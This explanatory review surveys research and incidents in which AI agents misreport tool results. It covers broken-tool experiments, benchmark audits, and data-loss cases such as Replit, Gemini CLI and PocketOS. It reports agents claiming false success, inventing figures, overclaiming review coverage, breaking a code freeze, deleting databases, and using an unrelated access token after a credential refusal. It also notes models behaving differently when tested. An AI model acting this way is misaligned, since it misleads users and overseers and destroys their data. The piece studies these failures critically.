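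### Failures that look like normal results

Both experiments use faults that researchers designed, so they cannot show how often real services fail without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested live commercial services from 27 vendors with slightly wrong requests of the kind a model might write. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for `vp` returned 28,417 people, while `vice_president` returned none because the service doesn't recognise the longer term. When the caller wrote the size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. All of these responses had a success status.

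Whether a bad request produced an error depended on the tool's documentation. If the schema listed the permitted values in a machine-checkable form, the caller got an error in all 111 cases. If only a sentence in the description gave the permitted values, the service failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on these services. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they reported to the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Several members of the team work for Monid, whose platform carried the calls, and the sample contains only services available there.

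Public research databases have the same weakness. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 of them, and 11 answered at least one as if it were valid. In one case, an ignored filter inflated a count by a factor of 691.

They also built a test in which agents had to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue met two or three given conditions. In the faulty runs, the server might ignore one condition and return a correctly formatted count of the wrong records. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs on average. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the newest models in any of these experiments, did so in 59.0% (Luna), 62.3% (Terra) and 89.4% (Sol).

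Sol was also the most accurate of the three when nothing was broken, with 98.6% correct. The two results are consistent, because an agent that carries out its calls carefully and copies the results faithfully will also copy a wrong result faithfully. The tool did return these wrong counts, and nothing in the response indicated a problem, so they are not confabulated tool outcomes in the strict sense. It would be unfair to blame the agent for them, but they still mislead the user.

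Agents also report results that they have been given reason to doubt. Dip and colleagues used a separate judge model to flag suspicious counts, based on extra queries to the same service. The harness passed the judge's verdict to the agents, but in 77.4% of the flagged runs the agents reported the flagged count anyway. In a related test, 40% of the wrong answers that followed a warning mentioned the warning. Failure to notice a fault therefore cannot fully explain false reports.

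### Developers' own broken-tool tests

AI companies have known about this problem since at least April 2025, when the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the claim, the model tended to defend it, in one case by saying it had used a laptop.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some of these tasks, the company switched off the model's tools or made them return error codes. In a test with a broken browsing tool, the share of deceptive answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version.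 In a set of coding tasks, it fell from 47% to 17%. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

Progress on the browsing test then nearly stopped. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, gives 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. Every call to the browsing tool in this test returned an error, so here too open errors did not prevent false answers. The questions required web research, but the model had presumably learned something about many of the subjects in training. It may have drawn on memory for its answers, as agents in Kaynar's tasks could have drawn on neighbouring files. Sethi's test ruled out the use of memory because its bank accounts were fictional.

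OpenAI also reports a much lower figure for real use. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from before GPT-5.2's release, an automated monitor flagged the model as deceptive in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category includes false statements about which tools ran or what they returned, as well as invented citations and overconfident answers. The two results are compatible because the browsing test measures what happens once the tool has failed, and in most conversations no tool fails.

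With later models, OpenAI moved further towards this second kind of measurement. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model write a new final turn for each, and labelled the results automatically. This method captures the ordinary mix of requests much better than an artificial test, but it makes it harder to tell whether a low rate of false reports means that the model reports failures honestly or that its tools rarely failed.

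An even broader figure comes from *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. It reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data without permission. The company called the number of cases low but said the rate was higher than for earlier models. It attributed the behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task".

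A model may also behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that this ability limits what its alignment tests can show. The company now automatically monitors all outside users' requests to that model that involve tools.

### Why models fill the gap

A language model writes text that is likely to follow the text it has received. In most records of people or programs looking something up, the lookup works and an answer comes next. An answer is therefore likely to follow a transcript that contains a question, a call and `status: ok`, while an error message makes an apology or a second attempt more likely. This would explain why signalling failure matters so much, and why a useless value where the result should be leads to more false answers than an empty space. Kaynar's payload experiment comes closest to testing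 this explanation, and on average its four models behaved as expected.

In an older experiment, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut off recorded runs partway through, added a faulty tool call and let the model continue. When the call left an argument empty, the share of completed tasks fell by 5.3 points for a small Qwen2.5 model and only 0.2 points for one ten times its size. When the call contained a wrong value instead, the share fell by 13.6 points for the small model and 13.0 for the large one. A missing argument is visible in the call itself, but after a wrong value the models tended to carry on, as in Gurram's experiment. GPT-4o, a model from the same period, lost only 2.4 points after a wrong value.

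The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes a test in which Qwen3 32B was asked for Apple's share price but had no tools. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had a tool called `get_stock_price`, then gave a price of $193.67. The post's rates mean little because each condition had only 6 to 14 trials. The post also reports that Llama models passed the test, but its table shows one of them making false claims at the same rate as Qwen3.

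Continuation alone doesn't explain why models answer after a warning. A second explanation is that training rewards answers more than admissions of failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that common tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, and an admission scores zero, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above 50%.

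This argument fits some tool failures better than others. A model that cannot browse may still have a fair chance of guessing a capital city or a company's founder. It has practically no chance of guessing a bank balance to the cent, so an accurate grader would not reward the guess. More relevant to such cases is OpenAI's suggestion, in its GPT-5 report, that models can learn to trick graders that make mistakes. A grader that cannot look up the account may reward an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, because it is specific and stated confidently.

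The fall from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 in OpenAI's browsing test shows that the behaviour can change a great deal between models. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 directly against it, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the company has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without this training. Even that comparison would show only that rewarding honesty helps, which doesn't establish that rewarding answers caused the problem.

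Reasoning is a more disputed cause. *The Reasoning Trap*, a 2025 paper, reported that training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, made them more likely to call missing or unsuitable tools. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their four agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every kind of fault, including from 38% to 52% with partial data. The researchers think written reasoning gives the agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete before using it.

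Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. *The Reasoning Trap* examines how training affects a model's choice of tools, while Kaynar's test examines how writing out its thoughts affects an existing model's final answer. Results for individual reasoning models are also inconclusive, since DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate in Kaynar's study and o3 had a very high one in OpenAI's. On present evidence, letting an agent reason before it answers seems to help, but the effect of reasoning training on false reports is unknown.

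The prompt is the easiest cause to test because a researcher can change it and leave everything else alone. Sethi and colleagues found the highest rate of dishonest reports with CrewAI's prompt, which most firmly demands a final answer, but CrewAI's procedure also differed, which weakens the comparison. They obtained a clearer result by adding a line in which the model had to state whether retrieval had succeeded. This gave the model a recognised way to report failure, and the dishonest rate dropped below 1%.

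OpenAI came across the same conflict by accident. It removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often models answered anyway. GPT-5.2 did so in 88.8% of cases when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and in 54% when the format was looser. A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to say that the chart is missing. But for GPT-5.1 the two rates were nearly the same (34.3% and 34.1%), so the same prompt can affect successive models very differently.

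Dip and colleagues tested whether permission to give no answer is enough to prevent wrong answers. When their seven open-weight models had no sign of a fault, telling them that a count might be impossible to determine had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. With a warning but without this permission, 70.1% were wrong. With both, 18.2% were wrong, though the rate ranged from zero to 59% between models. Among the newer models, when given both, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 2.3% of runs, Terra in 35.9% and Luna in 45.1%.

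## Audits that compare agents' reports with the recorded state

Audits measure how often agents give false reports in ordinary work. Researchers give agents ordinary tasks with working tools and compare each agent's final claim with the recorded state. Experiments with broken tools can't measure this rate, because the researchers decide how often the tools fail.

Most audits start with a small database, such as one of flight bookings or shop orders. A second language model plays a customer who asks the agent to change something. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct run would leave. Some audits also check for side effects. In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues fail any run that leaves a change the task doesn't call for, such as the deletion of an unrelated calendar. If a run leaves the database wrong, it is a false success when the agent reports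 the task as done, and an honest failure when the agent admits it did not finish.

The share of all runs that end in false success is the product of two rates:

*false successes per run* = *failure rate* × *share of failures reported as successes*

An experiment that breaks a tool in every run can estimate only the second rate, and only for that kind of fault.

### Customer service: 616 false successes in 9,876 runs

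Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, audited 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of the runs.

Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for set phrases. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as false successes, and those with phrases such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" counted as honest failures. Advani classified messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

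| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The three middle percentages are shares of failures. For a customer, the share of all runs that ended in a false claim of success matters more. It was about 6% overall and 10% in airline and retail tasks. Even if every ambiguous message was a false claim, the overall figure would be about 10%. A customer who hears "your refund has been processed" would also want to know how often such claims are false. If every successful airline and retail run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims in those two domains were false.

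Advani had people check 200 of the labels, and their labels matched the phrase search's in 91.5% of cases. A more serious weakness is that the method relies on the agent's wording and the grade for the whole run, and does not test each claim. Suppose an agent cancels a booking against the airline's rules and then truthfully reports the cancellation. The run fails, but the message contains "has been cancelled", so the phrase search labels it a false success. The people who checked the labels read whole runs, but they were asked to classify how each run closed, so the 616 may still include some cases like this.

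GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. In Kaynar's experiment with broken tools, by contrast, agents fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning. Reasoning may reduce false reports when a model uses it to inspect a result and increase them when the model uses it to justify a conclusion it has already reached, but neither study tested this.

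### Why telecom agents made so few false claims

Telecom agents failed in 11% of runs, compared with 22% for the others, and they falsely reported success in only 15 of their 442 failures. The simulated telecom customer could check the outcome independently, as a caller can see whether a phone has a signal again, while an airline customer in the same benchmark could not look inside the booking system.

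This would plausibly help because the agent learns about the failure before the conversation ends if it announces that the problem is solved and the customer replies that it isn't. The customer's reply works like an error message, and agents report failures more honestly when something alerts them to the failure.

However, customers could check the outcome in only one of the domains compared, and that domain differs from the others in many other ways. For example, phone troubleshooting may be more likely than a flight change to end in a handover to a technician, which counts as an honest failure. Advani calls the result "an observation rather than a causal claim". A better test would run the same tasks twice, changing only whether the customer can see the outcome.

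*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), an experiment with computer-aided design software, comes closer to this. Agents without a verification step said they were done in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts, the agent had produced a valid solid shape that failed at least one requirement. When the researchers made verification compulsory, in two different versions, these silent failures fell to five and four out of 156. Since the tasks and models stayed the same, the kind of task cannot explain the drop. But the experiment had only 13 tasks, and a compulsory check within the agent's work differs from a customer noticing that the phone still doesn't work.

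### The AppWorld replication

Advani repeated the audit on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. The agent finishes each task by writing `success` or `fail` in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written `success` in 1,425 (75.8%).

The 75.8% figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, and only failed runs in which the agent reported a status. Advani left out the other two designs because they never wrote `fail`, which made their status uninformative. Advani also excluded 1,042 runs of the remaining designs that stopped without writing any status. If all of these runs failed, false successes made up about 49% of failures in these two designs, close to the airline and retail figures.

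The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far too old to indicate current rates. The replication is useful mainly because it finds the same pattern without relying on set phrases.

It also suggests how the false claims arise. Agents reported 88% of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that admitted failure had made 37 calls on average, compared with 23 for those that falsely claimed success, and Advani infers that the latter stopped too early. Agents also made more false claims in the music app Spotify (94.5%) than in the shopping app Amazon (65.2%). Advani thinks this is because Amazon tasks require concrete steps, such as placing an order, where a failure is harder to hide.

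### Business workflows in ThinkingBox

A run can look complete in the log and still leave the database wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

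ThinkingBox is a test environment for such tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, with 66.5% of runs correct. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 241 workflows and in none on 106. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average, 65.4%, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 128 workflows. So a company that sees a workflow succeed once learns little about how the agent will do the next time.

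To see how many failures a less careful check would miss, the researchers then looked only at the logs of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of these runs, the agent had made at least one call to a tool that changes records and had closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. When the researchers compared the results with the correct database, they found wrong values in 78% of the failed runs, unintended extra changes in 43% and missing changes in 25%. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

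This analysis did not examine whether the closing messages were true, so the 67% is not a rate of false success. Two failed runs from the paper show why that matters. In the first, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to edit. The agent's call returned an error message saying that the employee already had access to the system. The agent then told him it had updated his access when it had not, which was a false success after a signalled failure.

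In the second run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay. Her records showed two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the company's rules allowed. The agent granted a third. Every tool call succeeded, and the agent correctly told her the new due date, so its report was true even though the database was wrong. Advani's phrase search would have mislabelled both runs. It would have called the first agent's message ambiguous because it contains none of the set phrases, and counted the second agent's as a false success because it contains "has been".

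ThinkingBox can also miss false reports. For 477 of the 507 workflows, the grade depends only on the database, so an agent that makes the right changes and describes them wrongly still passes.

Li, Ko and colleagues also sorted the failures by what had gone wrong. On average across 14 models, in about 80% of them the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. That share partly reflects the sorting rule, which gave this group priority when a run had several problems. Still, nobody had sabotaged these tools, and agents often cause signalled failures themselves by asking for something the system doesn't allow or searching with the wrong term.

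### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Reading something doesn't change the database, so to check whether an agent did it, the auditor has to use the log of tool results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used these logs to audit 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than those in Advani's audit. The agents had to review a set of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service, and report how they did the review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full.

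In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. The standard was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as opened. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 28% it did not mention the unopened files. The explicit false claims occurred in 36% of all runs, compared with 10% in Advani's airline and retail tasks.

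The two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that newer models are less honest. A booking agent can fail without knowing it, whereas the reviewing agents had a record of which files they had opened. A long review also gives an agent many chances to skip something. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

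Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in only 8 of 100 runs, but left the gap unmentioned in another 54. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 runs, but never simply left a gap unmentioned. An audit that counted only explicit claims would make Grok look much more reliable than it is.

### False assumptions that agents often recover from

Many errors within a run never reach the final report. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs in which an agent tried to fix problems in software projects. They looked for tool calls that relied on something that wasn't there, such as a missing file or function. These errors are in the call itself and don't involve a false report.

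Such calls appeared in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the runs that solved the problem, so a false assumption does not always ruin the task. The researchers could follow the agent's next steps in 1,606 cases. In about 70% of these, the agent later made a working version of the call, usually within three steps.

Much of the gap between failed and successful runs may come from run length rather than from these errors causing failures. Failed runs averaged about 30 calls and successful runs about 16, so failed runs had more chances for these errors to occur. The rates per call were much closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

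The method also favours errors that agents can recover from. The researchers found candidates by looking for calls that had produced an error, and an error gives the agent the information it needs to correct itself. The count would have missed calls with valid but wrong arguments, which agents in Gurram's experiment often failed to correct.

### Correct results from a broken procedure

All these audits concentrate on failed or incomplete work, whereas *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines runs that passed. It uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the database ends up right but the agent broke the procedure, for example by skipping a required check or telling the customer about a rule that doesn't exist. No run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success has a wrong end state.

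Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A judge model read each conversation and checked six requirements, including whether the agent followed the company's rules, reported data accurately and answered the customer's questions. The share of successful runs that broke at least one requirement ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3.

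These percentages combine serious and minor faults, since an unanswered question counts as much as a skipped authorisation. Of the six requirements, the most relevant to false reporting is that the agent's claims about its actions must match the calls it made. Agents broke this requirement in 1% to 21% of all runs, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never made the call.

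GPT-5 was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own runs. The researchers read all 131 cases it flagged as corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. That check supports the flagged cases but doesn't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed.

Because of corrupt successes, customers receive more false statements than false successes alone suggest. For example, an agent may issue the right refund but invent the confirmation number. An audit of the database would pass the run, and the customer would discover the problem only when they quoted the number to someone.

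### What simulated customers leave out

The simulated customer in ThinkingBox cooperates, keeps the same goal throughout and replies at most ten times. Real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds. The simulated conversation also ends before a false report has any consequences, such as a customer calling back a week later because the refund hasn't arrived.

Simulated customers also make errors, so some apparent failures by agents may be faults in the test. Cao and colleagues found that the customer in τ-bench sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. In ThinkingBox, an automated review marked 6.3% of 19,390 customer messages as unsupported by the facts of the task, but human reviewers agreed with these marks much less often than with the judgments that a message was sound.

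Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided these problems by using real conversations between developers and coding agents. They examined 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This measure is broader than false success, because one bad claim among many is enough to count a report, even if the work itself was fine.

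Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The most common type was overstated success, which accounted for 69% of the 339 claims. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of the agent's running time.

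These cases include only the false reports that somebody noticed. Developers can notice them more easily than most users because, like the telecom customers, they can test the result themselves. An airline passenger usually has to trust the agent's report until the day of the flight.

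## Incident reports: deleted files and databases

Incident reports come from real users who have lost data or believe they have, so they can show the consequences of an agent's false report. Two cases from July 2025 became well-known examples of agents destroying a user's work. In both, the agent wrongly told the user that the data was permanently lost, and in one, the agent may not have deleted anything.

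### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying it out on a Windows computer. He was not a developer and called himself a "curious product manager", according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.

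WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells what happened next from Gupta's own post. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran two commands:

```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, which here should have been the desktop, and the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The asterisk doesn't cover subfolders, so the agent tried to move those separately. Gupta found no new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to undo the move. It searched, found nothing and wrote, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data." It called the failure irreversible.

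According to Gupta, `mkdir` failed without an error, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and each file then overwrote the one before. This could happen because the Windows `move` command treats a destination that doesn't exist as a new name for the file.

| Command | If a folder called `new` exists | If nothing called `new` exists |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\new` | The file goes into the folder | The file moves up one level and becomes a file named `new` |
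| `move b.txt ..\new`, run next | The file goes into the folder | Windows asks before replacing the first file, but a batch script replaces it without asking |
| `move * ..\new`, with several files | All the files go into the folder | Windows stops with an error |
| `move a.txt ..\new\` | The file goes into the folder | Windows stops with an error |

Microsoft's documentation describes the exception for batch scripts, which are files of commands that run in sequence. An agent's harness might well run its commands that way, so an agent that moved files one at a time to a missing folder could destroy all but the last file. The last row shows that adding a backslash to the end of the destination protects against this. Windows then accepts only an existing folder, so a missing one produces an error instead of going unreported.

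However, the agent had used the asterisk. In a Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, several programmers objected that Windows refuses to move multiple files to a single file name. The command's built-in help, quoted on CodeProject, supports them, since it allows a new name only when the user is moving one file. One commenter thought Windows would instead create the missing folder, but that wouldn't destroy anything either. If the files had overwritten one another, the last one would also have survived under the new name, and commenters could not find that file in the agent's output.

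The last comment in the frontpage copy quotes a note that Gupta later added to his bug report: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." He apologised for the alarm and wrote that the agent's answers, and later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the technical objections, so the files were probably moved, not deleted.

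Nobody has established how they got there. One commenter had guessed that the agent did create the folder, but that its tool ran commands from an unexpected starting point, so the two dots didn't lead to the desktop. The agent had little chance of finding the files. It wrote that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, though they evidently hadn't prevented it from moving files out. Earlier in the same message, it had described the situation fairly accurately when it wrote that its commands had "sent your files to an unknown location". It should have stopped there, because nothing its tools had returned supported the further claim that the data was lost. That claim was a confabulated tool outcome, even though it exaggerated the failure.

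### Replit and the rollback that worked

Replit is a service that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an application and posting about it daily. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents his posts in chronological order.

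On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one part of a program. He then found that his database was gone. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, an instruction that *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes as a declared code freeze. In messages that Lemkin posted as screenshots, the agent admitted "a catastrophic error of judgement". It also told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not work for databases.

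On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. He went back to building, and the next day reported that the agent had broken another freeze almost immediately.

Accounts differ on where the invented data fits in this sequence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses that involve AI, reports that the agent deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It also describes about 4,000 invented user records, apparently created in the same incident by operations that seem to have masked the deletion. In The Register's account, Lemkin complained of fake data before he discovered the deletion. The article mentions the 4,000 fictional people later, in a list of other errors from a video he posted.

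If the agent created the fake records after emptying the database, they may have made it look full, but if it created them earlier, they more likely made a broken feature seem to work. Lemkin's published posts, as The Register reports them, fit the earlier timing slightly better but aren't conclusive.

Most of this is Lemkin's account. Replit had not commented when The Register published its article. The company's chief executive later called the event "unacceptable and should never be possible", as WinBuzzer reports, and Replit promised better guardrails. In effect, Replit accepted that the deletion happened. The chief executive's quoted words don't cover the invented records or the agent's advice about rollback. The evidence for those is Lemkin's posts and screenshots. His report that the rollback worked is fairly credible because it made his own story less dramatic.

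### How a false statement leads to damage

An agent's false belief about an earlier result can cause damage directly if the agent acts on it. The Gemini CLI case was the most widely told example, but it isn't an example of this if Gupta's later note is right.

A less famous but better example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on file systems for agents that lists more than 280 user reports. One user reported that Gemini CLI had received only part of some large files and then written that part back as the whole file, erasing the rest. According to the report, the agent made the loss worse when it tried to repair it with `git checkout`, a command that can restore an earlier saved version of a file and discard later changes. This resembles the experiments in which agents accepted partial data as complete, except that here the agent overwrote the source with that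 data. It is unclear from the complaint whether the tool had marked the text as cut off.

A commenter in the frontpage thread described a related error by GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The agent garbled a file while editing it, then announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. It deleted the file because it overestimated how much it could restore. By then, too little of the original remained in the text available to the model.

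A false report can also come after the damage and delay its repair, as happened in both of the July 2025 cases. Lemkin recovered his data by trying a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand, or put off the rollback until the backups expired. Gupta believed his agent for a while. His files were apparently intact on his own drive, but he would have lost them if he had stopped looking or wiped the computer.

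These two agents exaggerated the damage, whereas the audits of customer service and business software looked for agents that claimed success too readily. A report of damage also needs checking, even though a user may be more inclined to trust it because an admission of guilt doesn't look self-serving. Checks such as trying a restore on a copy or searching the whole drive usually take little effort compared with the loss.

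Even a serious mistake can be fixed quickly when the agent reports it accurately. Another commenter posted part of a session in which Claude was supposed to remove an unused function and instead deleted the program's main file. It then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake. Let me restore the file" and brought the file back with an undo command. The commenter thought this was the wrong command, but it worked because the prompt had told Claude to save a version after every command, so the deletion was the only change to undo.

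### Damage from commands that worked as written

Many large losses involve no false report. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing, when the system rejected its credentials. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. The token gave more access than its purpose required, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held PocketOS's live database and the backups stored alongside it. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Railway recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface to delay deletions.

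The agent made a real deletion call, and Railway's system carried it out. That account mentions no false statement by the agent about what the call had done, so there is no basis for counting the case as confabulation. The trouble also began with an explicit error. In the experiments, such errors generally made agents report more honestly, but here the agent looked for a way around the error.

Two months earlier, an agent working on DataTalks.Club's infrastructure deleted its live database and the automatic backups. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services and tracks them in a list called a state file. The deletion happened when the agent used an outdated state file to run `terraform destroy`, which removes the services listed in the file. Amazon, the hosting company, still had an internal copy and restored the data a day later.

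This case resembles the first route to damage, since the agent acted on wrong information about the system. But that information came from an old file, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent invented or misreported a result. Checking each agent's statements against its log would not have prevented the deletion, though comparing the state file with the running services might have.

A post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, provides a useful contrast with Gupta's case. The post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, also involves moving a folder from a Windows desktop. The move succeeded, but the agent then tried to delete the empty source folder without being asked. Because the command had nested quotation marks, Windows processed it as an instruction to delete everything on the C: drive. The user reported losing about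 200 GB of data and most installed programs, and had to reinstall Windows.

In its next reasoning step, written in Chinese, the agent stated that a quoting error had made the command delete the root of the drive, and that the move had succeeded. Both statements match the user's account. This agent correctly described a real catastrophe, though only after the files were gone, whereas the other agent announced one that probably had not happened.

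First-hand reports, which people often write under stress, contain mistakes too. The post describes the drive's free space falling from about 400 GB to 200 GB, but deleting files increases free space, so the user presumably meant used space. This error doesn't undermine the rest of the account, which includes the command itself.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists other losses from real commands:

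- One agent deleted a backup of a project's history during a clean-up, and the user could recover it only from a snapshot made by the file system.
- Another agent tried to remove an item called `nul`, a name that Windows reserves for its own use, and deleted every project folder on the drive.
- A user with five agents running found that files were disappearing and could not work out which agent was responsible.

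The last complaint can't be assigned to either route, because without a log nobody knows which agent acted or what it believed.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* finds that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because a copy existed where the agent could not reach it. These are only three cases, and the Cursor user seems to have had no such copy of the installed programs. Still, the three cases suggest that how severe a loss turns out to be may depend more on where the backups are than on whether the agent describes the loss truthfully.

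### Why a confession is weak evidence

The theory that Gupta's files had overwritten one another seems to have started with the agent, which suggested in its final message that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works, and he prepared his technical analysis with the help of AI. WinBuzzer then reported as fact that "the folder was never created", and Slashdot passed on a Mashable article that repeated the overwriting story. These reports all go back to one post, and partly to a guess by the agent whose behaviour they describe, so they don't count as independent sources.

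When a user asks a model to explain a mistake, the model works from the session transcript and the user's upset message. It is likely to respond with an apology and a plausible cause, whether or not that cause is correct. The words "gross incompetence" in the Gemini message do not explain how the error arose. Similarly, when Lemkin asked the Replit agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a scale of 100, the number it gave was not a measurement.

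Programmers in the frontpage thread disagreed about whether such questions are worth asking. One argued that a model can read a long transcript much faster than a person and may point to the step that went wrong. Some interfaces also hide parts of the transcript from the user but not from the model. Another suggested giving a model a made-up transcript and asking why it had taken the actions in it, and reported that the model would give reasons for things it had never done. This observation was informal and unpublished, but if a model explains invented actions as readily as real ones, its explanations are weak evidence about causes. Both commenters can be right, because a model can find a suspicious line in a log without knowing why it wrote that line.

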